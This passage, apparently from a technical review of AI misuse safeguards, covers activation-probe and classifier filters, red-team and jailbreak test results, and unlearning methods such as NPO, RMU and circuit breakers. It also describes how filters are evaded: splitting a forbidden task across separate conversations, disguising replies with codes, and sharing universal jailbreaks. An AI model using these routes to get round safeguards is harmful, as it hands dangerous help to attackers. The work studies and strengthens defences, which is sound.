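Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *W* is a list of weights, one per activation, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds *b*. The function σ turns this total into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. Training sets only *W* and *b*. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

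A score for each token by itself would be too jumpy, because an odd word can produce a high score in a harmless sentence and a single alarm stops the reply. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the sums over the last *M* tokens before applying σ:

*z̄*ₜ = (1/*M*) Σ (*W*ᵀψₜ₋ₖ + *b*), for *k* from 0 to *M* − 1

In training, they averaged over a window of *M* = 16 tokens. Suppose that ordinary words give a sum of −4 and one strange word gives +8. Alone, that word would score above 0.999 and stop the reply. Averaged with the 15 words before it, it gives (15 × (−4) + 8)/16 = −3.25, which σ converts to a score of about 0.04. A passage in which every word gives +3 still averages +3 and scores about 0.95. The live system uses a running average instead of the 16-token window because it needs only one stored number.

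Another problem in training is that each example has one label for the whole exchange. Two conversations can begin with the same harmless sentences, and only one of them turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe's score on the shared opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues give the most weight in training to the tokens with the highest scores, so the penalty is almost zero when the probe rates the opening harmless and heavy when it raises a confident false alarm.

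The probe almost matched the larger of the two separate classifiers on recorded attacks. The probe and that classifier made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe checks everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then decides using a weighted sum of both scores, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Since a probe needs the model's activations, a business that builds on another company's hosted model cannot add one.

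| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per thousand queries | Refusals on production traffic | Computation, relative to the earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Joint classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
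| Final system, with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The vulnerability counts are too small to show that the final system is harder to break than the cascade. At the cascade's rate, testers would have found one or two serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they found one. The evidence for scoring request and reply together is better. The three systems that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries combined, less than half the earlier design's rate. For the last two systems, the researchers also gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria, which probably made the attackers' work easier.

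The 3.5% is a share of the computation the earlier filters used, not of the computation needed to run the model. If the rebuilt earlier design added the same 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the final system would add a little under 1% to the model's computation.

The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% also needs careful interpretation because the figures come from different papers. The first is an increase over a model without classifiers, measured on 5,000 conversations. The second is the share of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that the final system flagged in a month-long trial. In the second paper's comparison, the earlier design refused only 0.073%, and the final system refused slightly more than the cascade.

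### Refusals in a million exchanges

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, 10 of them are harmful, and the filter catches all 10. At a refusal rate of 0.38%, the filter refuses 3,800 exchanges, and 3,790 of those refusals are false. At 0.05%, it refuses 500, and 490 of those, or 98%, are false.

This does not make it a bad filter, because it wrongly refuses only 490 of 999,990 harmless requests, about one in 2,000. Nearly all its refusals are false because harmful requests are so rare. For half of the refusals to be correct, the filter could wrongly refuse only 10 harmless requests a day, about a fiftieth of the current number. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence against the person who received it, and a company that suspended accounts after one refusal would mostly suspend innocent people.

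Suppose the filter catches only nine of the ten, and lowering the threshold would catch the tenth but add 500 refusals a day. A developer worried about a pathological virus might well accept that, while one worried about rude jokes probably would not. Sharma and colleagues' prototype, with its 44% refusal rate, would have refused 440,000 exchanges a day.

False refusals also affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, and the probe that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A false refusal rate of 0.05% over all traffic could therefore be several times higher for a chemistry teacher.

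More training will not remove all of these errors, because some harmful and legitimate requests look the same. Timm and colleagues had pairs of outside specialists rate technical requests written to be unmistakably harmful. The specialists largely agreed on biology, radiological and nuclear topics, and cybersecurity, but agreed less on chemistry and explosives, because the same procedures and materials can have educational, industrial or safety uses. If specialists cannot tell from the words alone, a filter given only the words will also make mistakes. Developers can add information about who is asking, such as by giving verified professionals different settings.

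### What no filter can judge

Glukhov and colleagues argue that some failures would remain however good the classifier became. They make three arguments, which depend on different assumptions.

Whether a piece of code is malicious depends on what it does when it runs. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, implies that no general procedure can decide this correctly for every program from its text. A filter that blocked all malicious code, and only malicious code, would have to be such a procedure. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised machines with unlimited memory, but they point out that virus detection runs into much the same difficulty on real computers.

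Another concerns disguised replies, and it holds for texts of limited length. Suppose a filter checks only replies and judges them by meaning, so that an encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it. Suppose too that the model can apply any code a user describes. Take any forbidden text and any permitted text. Some reversible code turns the first into the second. The user may know that code, so the permitted text may be the forbidden one in disguise, and the filter has to block it. The same goes for every other permitted text. Writing Σⁿ for the set of all texts up to length *n*, the only consistent choices are

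*P* = ∅ or *P* = Σⁿ

which means blocking everything or nothing.

Both assumptions are open to challenge. Judging by the GPQA scores, models make mistakes when they apply complicated codes, though Glukhov and colleagues expect tools such as code interpreters to help. The other assumption, that the filter cannot see the user's instructions, does not hold for a joint classifier, which sees the request where the user normally has to explain the code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover filters that use both sides of the conversation, and they leave aside methods that use the model's internal activations. The designs in the 2026 study use both sides of the conversation, internal activations, or all of these, so the disguise argument applies much less to them than to a simple output filter.

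The last argument still holds despite these improvements. A user can split a forbidden task into harmless parts, ask for each part in a separate conversation and put the answers together. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each of its functions can be harmless on its own. They note that Isaac Asimov described the same loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, in which several robots each do something innocent and a person ends up poisoned. Even a filter that makes no mistakes cannot catch this if it checks one conversation at a time, because each conversation is harmless.

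Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argue in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that even perfect unlearning would need to be paired with a filter, because users can supply the knowledge the model lacks. They expect that filter to be limited for the reasons Glukhov and colleagues give.

### Filters that only raise the cost

These worst-case results establish that some attack will get through, but not how long an attacker would need to find it. Glukhov and colleagues do not conclude that filters are useless. They want developers to treat the problem as one of security, where tools such as access controls and user monitoring help manage many risks that nobody can eliminate.

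For a filter meant to make attacks take more effort, the time it takes to break is a better measure than whether anyone can break it. The one universal jailbreak against the joint classifier took 100 hours, compared with an average of 27 hours against the earlier design, though this is a single case. Sharma and colleagues also offer a rough model of a process with many steps. They assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step, a figure taken from their most successful tester. For ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps are not independent, and an attacker can try again, so the model illustrates how partial protection adds up but is not a prediction.

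Splitting a task requires knowledge more than time. The user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together, and the untrained person whom Sharma and colleagues want to stop is the least likely to know this. That weakens the argument, but Glukhov and colleagues warn that users may sometimes get the plan from the model itself. A better classifier would not make splitting a task harder, but checking a user's conversations together might. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists better handling of context across conversations among the changes to the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model.

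The argument about attackers' effort also has a weakness, because an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can share it. Then only one person has to spend the hundred hours, at least until the developer notices and closes the gap.

### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic ran both of its studies on its own products, and independent tests have been less reassuring. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises two years of testing, in which the institute found some way around the safeguards of every system it examined. Protection was improving, however. Computer Weekly reported that the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

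In February 2026 the institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This matters because filters slow attackers mainly by taking up their time, which automation can save. Later that year AISI tested the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent.

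Timm and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, in June and July 2026. They built 1,000 attacks by combining published techniques at random, and an experienced tester built another 500. They tried these on leading models from four companies and called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas, four concerning weapons and one cyberattacks. Of the random attacks, 63 were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the tester's attacks, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. None of the attacks were universal against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, or against those companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

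These tests cover each company's whole service, so they cannot separate the effect of the filters from that of refusal training. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which is plausible, but they didn't test this. They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which are the kind most likely to work against a strong defence, so a clean result in their test doesn't show that a service would resist such attacks. This omission may explain why they found no weakness in GPT-5.5 although AISI had, or OpenAI may have fixed the weakness in the meantime.

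Defences can also be strong in one area and weak in another. The expert found 10 universal attacks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against its successor, Grok 4.5, but the newer model did about as badly or worse in the other four areas.

Timm and colleagues estimated that finding one universal jailbreak by random search would cost someone who already had their tools about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could give only a lower limit for the models that resisted the search, and the cost differed more than a hundredfold between the weakest and strongest models. One company's strong filter does not raise the cost for an attacker who can get the same help from another company's model.

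## Unlearning a topic in a model that is already trained

To unlearn a topic, a developer trains the finished model a little more so that it gets worse at that topic but stays as good as possible at everything else. Unlike a filter, this changes the model itself.

The developer first chooses a forget set, a retain set and an objective, which is a formula that measures how far the model is from the desired result. Training then adjusts the weights step by step to reduce that distance. Afterwards the developer tests the model on the topic and on general ability. If the model still knows too much about the topic or has lost too much general ability, the developer changes the settings and runs the training again.

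### Choosing the forget set and the retain set

The forget set for a topic can only be a sample of the texts that taught the model about it. For biology, Li and colleagues used the PubMed papers that WMDP's question writers had worked from. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub, the code-hosting site, for documents on WMDP's subjects and kept the most relevant passages. They did not train on the questions themselves, because they wanted to know whether training on a limited sample would also remove knowledge of the rest of the subject. But the biology questions were based on the same papers used for training, so a low WMDP score is weaker evidence of this wider loss than it seems. The 122 private questions came from the same project, so they don't settle whether the wider loss occurred either.

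As with the pictures of Spider-Man, a forget set can leave out related material or include too much. Including too much is hard to avoid with a topic, because a paper about a dangerous virus also contains ordinary cell biology, statistics and English grammar. Training the model against the paper also trains it against all of these unless something counteracts this.

The retain set is harmless text used to preserve the model's other abilities. Li and colleagues found that their method worked better when this text was very different from the forget set, because similar text taught the model some of the unwanted material again. They therefore used Wikipedia text, although they had also collected harmless text closer to the forget set, such as general biology. General encyclopedia articles do little to teach the model the difference between safe and dangerous virology, and Li and colleagues link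 the damage to the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security to this choice. They still published the subject-specific sets in the hope that later methods could use them.

They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general ability. They also worried about cybersecurity, where defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers. They suggest giving the public the unlearned model and approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, the original, an arrangement that works only for a hosted model.

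### Gradient ascent

In ordinary training, the model predicts each next token of a text, and training changes the weights to make the correct token more probable. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text. The gradient shows how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and training moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. **Gradient ascent** reverses the direction for the forget set. Training now minimises

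𝓛_GA = 𝔼_F [log π_θ(*y* | *x*)]

Here π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the continuation *y* after the text *x*, and 𝔼_F is the average over the forget set. If the model gives Susan's number a probability of 0.5, the logarithm is about −0.7. At a probability of 0.001 it is about −6.9, which is an improvement under this formula.

Gradient ascent runs training backwards in the hope of undoing it. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that the logarithm has no lower limit, so the training has no point at which to stop. The paper also shows why the training does not slow down, using a simple classifier that gives the correct answer a probability *p*. The size of each training step is proportional to 1 − *p*. In ordinary training *p* approaches 1, so the steps shrink and the model settles. In gradient ascent *p* approaches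 0, so the steps grow to their full size and stay there, even after the model has lost the example. Each of these steps changes weights that the model needs for other things.

Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. They demonstrated it on TOFU, a public test with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. They first taught all the authors to Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta, and then had it unlearn some of them. Because the authors are fictitious, the researchers could also train a copy that had never seen the ones to be forgotten, and use a statistical test to compare the two models' answers. They counted a test result above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, because the test then finds no clear difference between the models. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent did best at its sixth step and then deteriorated drastically. Zhang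 and colleagues found that the best step varied from case to case with no visible pattern, so a developer could not easily tell when to stop training.

The usual remedy is to add a second term for the retain set:

𝓛 = 𝓛_forget + λ · 𝓛_retain

The number λ sets how much the retain set counts. The retain term can be the ordinary training loss, or a penalty for any difference between the new model's predictions and the original's on the same text. The two terms often pull the weights in opposite directions. Ren and colleagues describe methods that scale both gradients to the same length before combining them, so that neither dominates, and methods that freeze the weights that matter most for general ability. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a retain term alone did not prevent gradient ascent from collapsing.

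### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy changes the forget term. They started from preference optimization, a common way to train assistants on pairs of replies in which people preferred one to the other. Their method, **negative preference optimization** (NPO), treats each text in the forget set as the worse reply and drops the better one:

𝓛_NPO = (2/β) · 𝔼_F [log(1 + (π_θ(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*))^β)]

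Here π_ref is the probability that the original model gave to the same text, and β is a setting. As π_θ falls towards zero, the loss also approaches zero, and it now cannot go any lower.

The practical effect is that NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight for each example:

*W* = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β)

At the start the two probabilities are equal and *W* is 1. If β is 1, *W* is about 0.18 once the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and 0.002 once it has fallen to a thousandth, so a text the model has already forgotten has almost no further effect on the weights. When β is very close to 0, *W* stays near 1 and the method is nearly the same as gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion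 to the logarithm of that number under NPO, which is much slower but does not stop.

On TOFU, NPO with a retain term was the only method that achieved meaningful forgetting of 10% of the authors while keeping most of the model's general ability. Surprisingly, raising the retain term's weight from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general ability, though raising it to 5 made forgetting worse. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, which is close to how a model never trained on the author would behave. The best weight depends on the task, and they used 5 to forget half of the authors and 12 to forget 90%.

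TOFU is an easy case because the forget set contains everything the model learned about each author, and the model learned it recently, in a separate round of training. A model's knowledge of virology comes from many texts spread throughout its training, so success on TOFU is only limited evidence that a method can remove knowledge of dangerous topics.

### RMU

Gradient ascent and NPO act on the model's output probabilities, while **RMU** (representation misdirection for unlearning) acts on its internal activations. A language model consists of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's activations into new ones. RMU trains the model so that the activations at one chosen layer become useless whenever the text concerns the forbidden topic.

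In an early version of their method, Li and colleagues calculated where to push the activations. They prompted the model as a novice in a subject and as an expert in it, and used the difference. RMU, which replaced this, pushes towards a direction that somebody draws at random before training begins. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its objective as

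𝓛_RMU = 𝔼_F ‖*h*(*x*_F) − *c*·*u*‖² + α · 𝔼_R ‖*h*(*x*_R) − *h*₀(*x*_R)‖²

The first term covers the forget texts *x*_F, and the second covers the retain texts *x*_R. The model being trained has activation *h*, and a frozen copy of the original model has activation *h*₀. The target lies at distance *c* along a random direction *u* of length 1. The weight α sets how much the retain texts count. Double bars mean the length of a vector.

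Suppose an activation consists of just two numbers. Let *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *c* = 10, so that the target is (6, 8), and let α = 100. The activation on a forget text is (2, 1). The forget term is then

(2 − 6)² + (1 − 8)² = 16 + 49 = 65

The model has not changed yet, so the retain term is zero and the forget term alone determines the first step. Its gradient is 2 × (2 − 6, 1 − 8) = (−8, −14). A step of size 0.1 against the gradient moves the activation by (0.8, 1.4), to (2.8, 2.4), and the forget term drops to 41.6.

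Training can only move this activation by changing weights, some of which also affect the activations on other texts. If the activation on a retain text moves a tenth as far, by (0.08, 0.14), the retain term becomes 100 × (0.0064 + 0.0196) = 2.6, and the total is 44.2, well below the original 65. But if it moves half as far, by (0.4, 0.7), the retain term is 65 and the total is 106.6, which is above the original. The next training steps would then push the weights back, and the model would forget less. Texts on ordinary virology have a lot in common with texts on dangerous virology, but if the retain set contains no virology, the formula doesn't include how far the activations on ordinary virology texts have moved.

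Dang and colleagues explain why the model then fails on the topic. If training succeeds, the activation is close to the target *c*·*u* for every token of every forget text, so the later layers receive almost the same input whatever the text says. The scores for the next token become more random and the model less confident, so it writes something wrong or nonsensical. The derivation assumes that the activations differ from the target only by a small random error.

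Dang and colleagues found that RMU training fails to converge if the activations on forget texts are already longer than *c*, which makes RMU less effective in the middle and later layers. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, sets *c* according to the length of the activation and works in most layers. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes separately tuning the target layer, the layers whose weights may change, and *c*.

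RMU can also damage knowledge the model should keep. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU and related methods for pushing activations without regard to which features they carry, which does harm where forget and retain knowledge overlap, as in the toy example's second case. When Xiao, Xu and colleagues applied RMU to a Llama model with biology as the topic, in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), the model's MMLU score fell from 65.1% to 45.5%. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) proposes a gentler method. RMU collapses all forget activations to a single point, whereas the newer method only removes the connection between an activation and the next token. Activations on different forget texts can then still differ, for instance by representing different occupations.

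*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) shows that the random direction can be replaced with a meaningful one. When the target was a direction that represents truthfulness, two models unlearned the dangerous material and also did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The choice of target can therefore change behaviour unrelated to the topic.

### Circuit breaking

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) builds on RMU's idea but targets harmful replies instead of a topic. Refusal training has to recognise a harmful request in each of the endless ways a user can phrase it. Zou and colleagues reasoned that the activations from which a model writes a harmful reply are much the same however the user asked, so disrupting those activations should be enough.

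They tried a random target and found it "neither necessary nor optimal". Their preferred loss makes the new activation on harmful text orthogonal, or at right angles, to the original one:

𝓛_s = max(0, cos(*h*(*x*_s), *h*₀(*x*_s)))

The cosine is 1 when the two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activation is (2, 1), then (−1, 2) satisfies the formula, since 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. The maximum keeps the formula from going below 0, so training doesn't push the new activation to point the opposite way. Unlike RMU's formula, this one has no target length to tune. As in RMU, a retain term holds the activations on harmless text in place. Training starts with all the weight on the disruption term and gradually shifts weight to the retain term until the two count equally.

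In place of a forget set, Zou and colleagues used a collection of harmful replies. They removed the requests that prompted the replies, because a model that already refuses harmful requests would not produce the harmful activations if it saw the request first. The retain set contained ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound harmful. For Llama 3, they added examples of proper refusals so that the model would continue to decline politely.

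They then tested two models under ten conditions, nine of them attacks. A Mistral model complied with 9.8% of harmful requests on average, down from 76.7% before circuit breaking, and its score on a test of conversation fell only from 7.60 to 7.53. A Llama 3 model's compliance fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. These are the developers' own tests, and they measure harmful replies. The training does not penalize correct answers to multiple-choice questions about virology, so circuit breaking may leave that knowledge usable in forms that do not resemble the harmful replies in the data.

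### Testing and adjusting

MMLU is a poor measure of whether a model can still hold a conversation. Li and colleagues tried an older method, LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with other terms, on the model Zephyr-7B. Its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 45.2%, which is still far above guessing. But its conversation score fell from 7.33 to 1.00, leaving it nearly useless as an assistant. It had also forgotten very little, since it still answered 59.5% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, down from 65.5%.

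A developer should therefore test conversation as well as multiple-choice knowledge. If the model has lost too much, the developer can train for fewer steps, increase λ or α, or choose a retain set closer to what was lost. If it has forgotten too little, the opposite changes may help, or the forget set may need more material. Each change can undo the gains from another, so the developer tries many combinations and picks a compromise.

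### What the user sees

Two models can do equally badly on WMDP and still give very different replies.

| Method | Typical reply about the forgotten material |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Repeated words or gibberish |
| Training the model to answer "I don't know" | "I don't know", sometimes to common-sense questions too |
| NPO with a retain term | A fluent answer that is wrong |
| RMU | A wrong or nonsensical answer |
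| Circuit breaking | A refusal, or incoherent text if an attack gets past the refusal |

A fluent wrong answer best fits the definition of unlearning, because a model that had never seen an author's biography would probably also make up a plausible birthplace. Zhang and colleagues therefore count NPO's invented answers as a success. They regard gibberish and constant professions of ignorance as tolerable only if the aim is to keep certain content from appearing.

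The ranking may be reversed for the person who asked. If a model that has unlearned Susan's number makes up another one, a stranger may get her calls. A medical student who gets a confident wrong answer about a virus can't tell that the developer altered the model's answers on that subject, whereas a refusal would at least send the student to a textbook. The same wrong answer may usefully mislead someone planning an attack, but the developer can't give it only to that person. Gibberish deceives nobody, but it looks like a fault in the product and suggests to an attacker that the developer removed something on that subject.

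### The same fact in another format

A model may unlearn a fact only in the form in which the forget set presents it. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tested this in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* with facts about 200 famous people, such as the year Stephen King was born. They asked for each fact as a plain question, a fill-in-the-blank sentence and a multiple-choice question, and measured how much unlearning had reduced the probability of the correct answer.

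Training on refusals, which used questions and answers, reduced the probability of the correct answer by 58% for plain questions, 34% for fill-in-the-gap questions and 5% for multiple choice. Gradient ascent, which trained on running text, reduced it by 49% for fill-in-the-gap questions and 20% for multiple choice. Ye and colleagues saw similar patterns with NPO and another preference method. They attribute these patterns to the training making particular words less likely. A model that can no longer write "1947" can still answer "A" when 1947 is option A, because the training did not make the letter less likely.

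Ye and colleagues used only ordinary questions in different formats, with no special attacks. All four methods in this experiment work on the model's outputs, so the figures don't directly measure how well RMU or circuit breaking would do. Ye and colleagues think the solution is to change the model's internals. They propose an edit that redirects one concept to another, so that a question about Stephen King retrieves the model's information about Donald Trump. In their tests, this edit held up much better across formats, though it also produces wrong answers.

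WMDP uses only multiple-choice questions, the format in which output-based methods did worst, so a developer can hardly get a low score just by making certain words less likely. But a model could lose the ability to choose the right letter and still write out the facts in a paragraph, so a test in one format is not enough. The problem was still open in mid-2026. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that current benchmarks measure whether a model expresses the material but cannot certify that it is gone.

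### Suppression inside the weights

Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by intention, classing gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal and RMU as suppression. But they also discuss evidence that many attempts at removal end up as suppression.

Gradient ascent makes new updates to the finished model. Although it is called a reversal, it does not undo the original updates, which also depended on billions of other examples. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, gradient ascent leaves the underlying representations largely intact, while influence-based methods, which estimate how each training example shaped the weights, have a deeper effect. However, those estimates rest on approximations that do not strictly hold in large models.

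In the early version of RMU, Li and colleagues changed the weights of only three neighbouring layers, so every other layer kept its original weights and whatever it contributed to the topic. Xiao and colleagues report that common unlearning methods mostly change activations along a few dominant directions, and that a little further training usually reverses more than 90% of the change along those directions.

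Removing a topic from a trained model may still be possible, but anyone who claims to have done it has to prove it. Until tests show otherwise, a developer should regard all four methods as suppression built into the weights.

### "Unlearning" that leaves the weights alone

Ren and colleagues define unlearning broadly enough to include methods that don't change the model's weights, such as adding text to the prompt or using a program to adjust the model's scores for the next word.

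*GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that filters a model's answers without further training. A small classifier first decides whether a request concerns something on the forget list. If it does, the system finds the most similar answer in the forget set and extracts the phrases that must not appear. While the model writes, the system rejects any continuation that contains one of these phrases or a word too close to it in meaning. Deng and colleagues chose this design because they think further training blurs the line between what a model should forget and what it should keep. On TOFU, the model's score for general ability stayed the same, as expected, because the system does not change the model itself.

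GUARD is therefore a guardrail, a combination of input and output filter that has to keep a copy of the forbidden answers.

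## Comparing filters and unlearning on the same tests

Filters and unlearning serve the same purpose for an ordinary user of a hosted model, so researchers can put the same questions to a filtered model and an unlearned one and compare the scores. In 2024, Thaker and colleagues did this on three unlearning benchmarks built by other groups. Another group had briefly tried a prompt on one of them, but this was the first comparison to cover several. Thaker and colleagues used simple guardrails because they wanted to know whether the extra work of further training was worth it. They assumed a user who asks openly, so their scores don't measure how well either method resists attack.

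### A one-line prompt against Harry Potter

In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters forget the Harry Potter books. They paired words from the books with neutral substitutes and trained a second model further on the books. They used both to work out what a model without knowledge of the books might have written, then trained the original model on that text. Their test has 300 questions about the books, and GPT-4 rates how much familiarity with the books each answer shows, from 0 to 5.

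Thaker and colleagues replaced all of this with an instruction to answer as if the model had never known the books, ending with "Don't tell anyone that you unlearned anything." This cut the small model's familiarity score by half, though 20 steps of Eldan and Russinovich's training cut it further. The same instruction worked better on larger models. A Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters scored lower with the prompt than the small model did after those 20 steps, and GPT-4 with the prompt did better than every Llama model, including the retrained ones. Thaker and colleagues concede that this compares different models. Still, the pattern fits how system prompts work, since they depend on the model's ability to follow instructions. One of the small model's replies stated that it had never heard of a certain potion and then named it. GPT-4 also revealed knowledge of the books, completing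 a sentence about a boy's invitation to a school of "magic and wizardry" before apologising that it could give no further details.

The prompt also affected answers that had nothing to do with Harry Potter. HellaSwag tests common sense by asking the model to pick the likeliest of four endings to a description. The prompt lowered the small model's score from 0.577 to 0.189, while 120 steps of unlearning lowered it only to 0.557. The model with the prompt did worse than random guessing, which would score 0.25, and that is hard to explain as lost knowledge. Thaker and colleagues think such models may be very sensitive to how a question is phrased. Scores on two other tests hardly changed (OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, went from 0.338 to 0.336), so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage.

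### Four filters for fictitious authors

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. The task is to make a model that has learned about all 200 forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. A one-line prompt had no effect on the model, which had memorised its answers and kept giving them word for word.

Thaker and colleagues therefore put an output filter behind the model and tried four versions of it.

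| Output filter | Forget questions blocked, for 2, 10 and 20 authors | Other questions answered correctly, for 2, 10 and 20 authors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked whether the reply concerns a listed author | 95%, 97.5%, 92.2% | 99.8%, 99.6%, 99.5% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), asked the same | 82.5%, 99.5%, 92.5% | 75.3%, 9.9%, 21.2% |
| The same Llama 2 with a trained classifier on top | 97%, 99%, 97% | 99%, 99%, 93% |
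| Keyword search for the authors' names | 100%, 94%, 92% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

With ten names on its list, the untrained Llama 2 filter blocked 99.5% of the questions it should have blocked, more than any of the other three filters did with the same ten names, but it also blocked nearly everything else. Any filter can reach 100% on forget questions by refusing every request, so that number means little without the share of other questions the filter blocked.

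GPT-4 did well, perhaps because it had written TOFU's biographies. But it would be an awkward choice for many real cases. Thaker and colleagues give the example of a hospital that cannot send patient data to another company's model. The trained classifier avoids this problem. Training it takes a single graphics card and does not change the Llama model's weights.

Keyword search, the crudest method, did at least as well overall as any other, because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author. With real requests, a keyword filter on Susan's name would miss a question about "the woman who edits the club newsletter", and it would block questions about every other Susan. TOFU's own, subtler measure divides the probability the model gives to false answers by the probability it gives to a correct one. But most of the correct answers contain the author's name, so the keyword filter reduces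 their probability to zero and the ratio is undefined.

These results show that filters can do well on TOFU, but not that they beat unlearning there. Thaker and colleagues say they measure general ability differently from the original TOFU paper, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

### Questions about weapons

The output filter that had worked on TOFU could not be used on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, because a reply such as "B" gives the filter nothing to judge. Thaker and colleagues filtered the input instead. They asked Llama 2 whether each question would suit a general college exam in biology or computer science, and if it would not, they told the model being tested to give a random incorrect answer. A preliminary check of each question's subject let history and law questions through. They also tried using no filter and prompting the model to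 answer incorrectly if the query could be used to create a weapon.

For RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations on a chosen topic, they copied the scores that Li and colleagues had published. (An earlier version of that paper, with more questions and an earlier form of the method, reported a fall in biology from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the figures here.)

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security | All of MMLU | Conversation (out of 10) |
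|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 63.7% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 52.4% | 65.0% | 58.1% | 7.33 |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 45.8% | 25.9% | 45.0% | 57.1% | 7.10 |
| Prompt | 48.7% | 39.8% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 66.0% | 46.1% | 6.81 |
| Input filter | 47.5% | 37.4% | 35.3% | 48.2% | 64.0% | 56.6% | 6.48 |
| Trained classifier | 32.8% | 40.5% | 38.2% | 50.0% | 66.0% | 55.7% | 6.45 |

RMU lowered the model's score on WMDP biology, which tests hazardous knowledge, by 32.5 points, twice the input filter's 16.2. But RMU also reduced the model's score in ordinary virology to the level of guessing, while the filter lowered it by only about four points. For each point lost in virology, the filter lowered the WMDP biology score by nearly four points and RMU by a little over one. A developer who needs the lowest possible score on the dangerous questions would still choose RMU, because the model with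 the filter answered almost half of them correctly.

The averages over all of MMLU are nearly equal and hide this difference. The filter did worse on the conversation test, probably because that test includes science and programming questions that a college-exam rule can misjudge. The filtered model scored 54% on college computer science (not in the table), four points above the unprotected one. A filter can't add to a model's knowledge of computer science, so differences of a few points in a single subject are not worth interpreting.

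In chemistry, RMU's score is identical to the unprotected model's. Li and colleagues doubted that the benefit of unlearning chemistry would justify the damage, so they didn't try it. Thaker and colleagues correctly report that their filter did 10 points better there, but that result doesn't compare the two methods.

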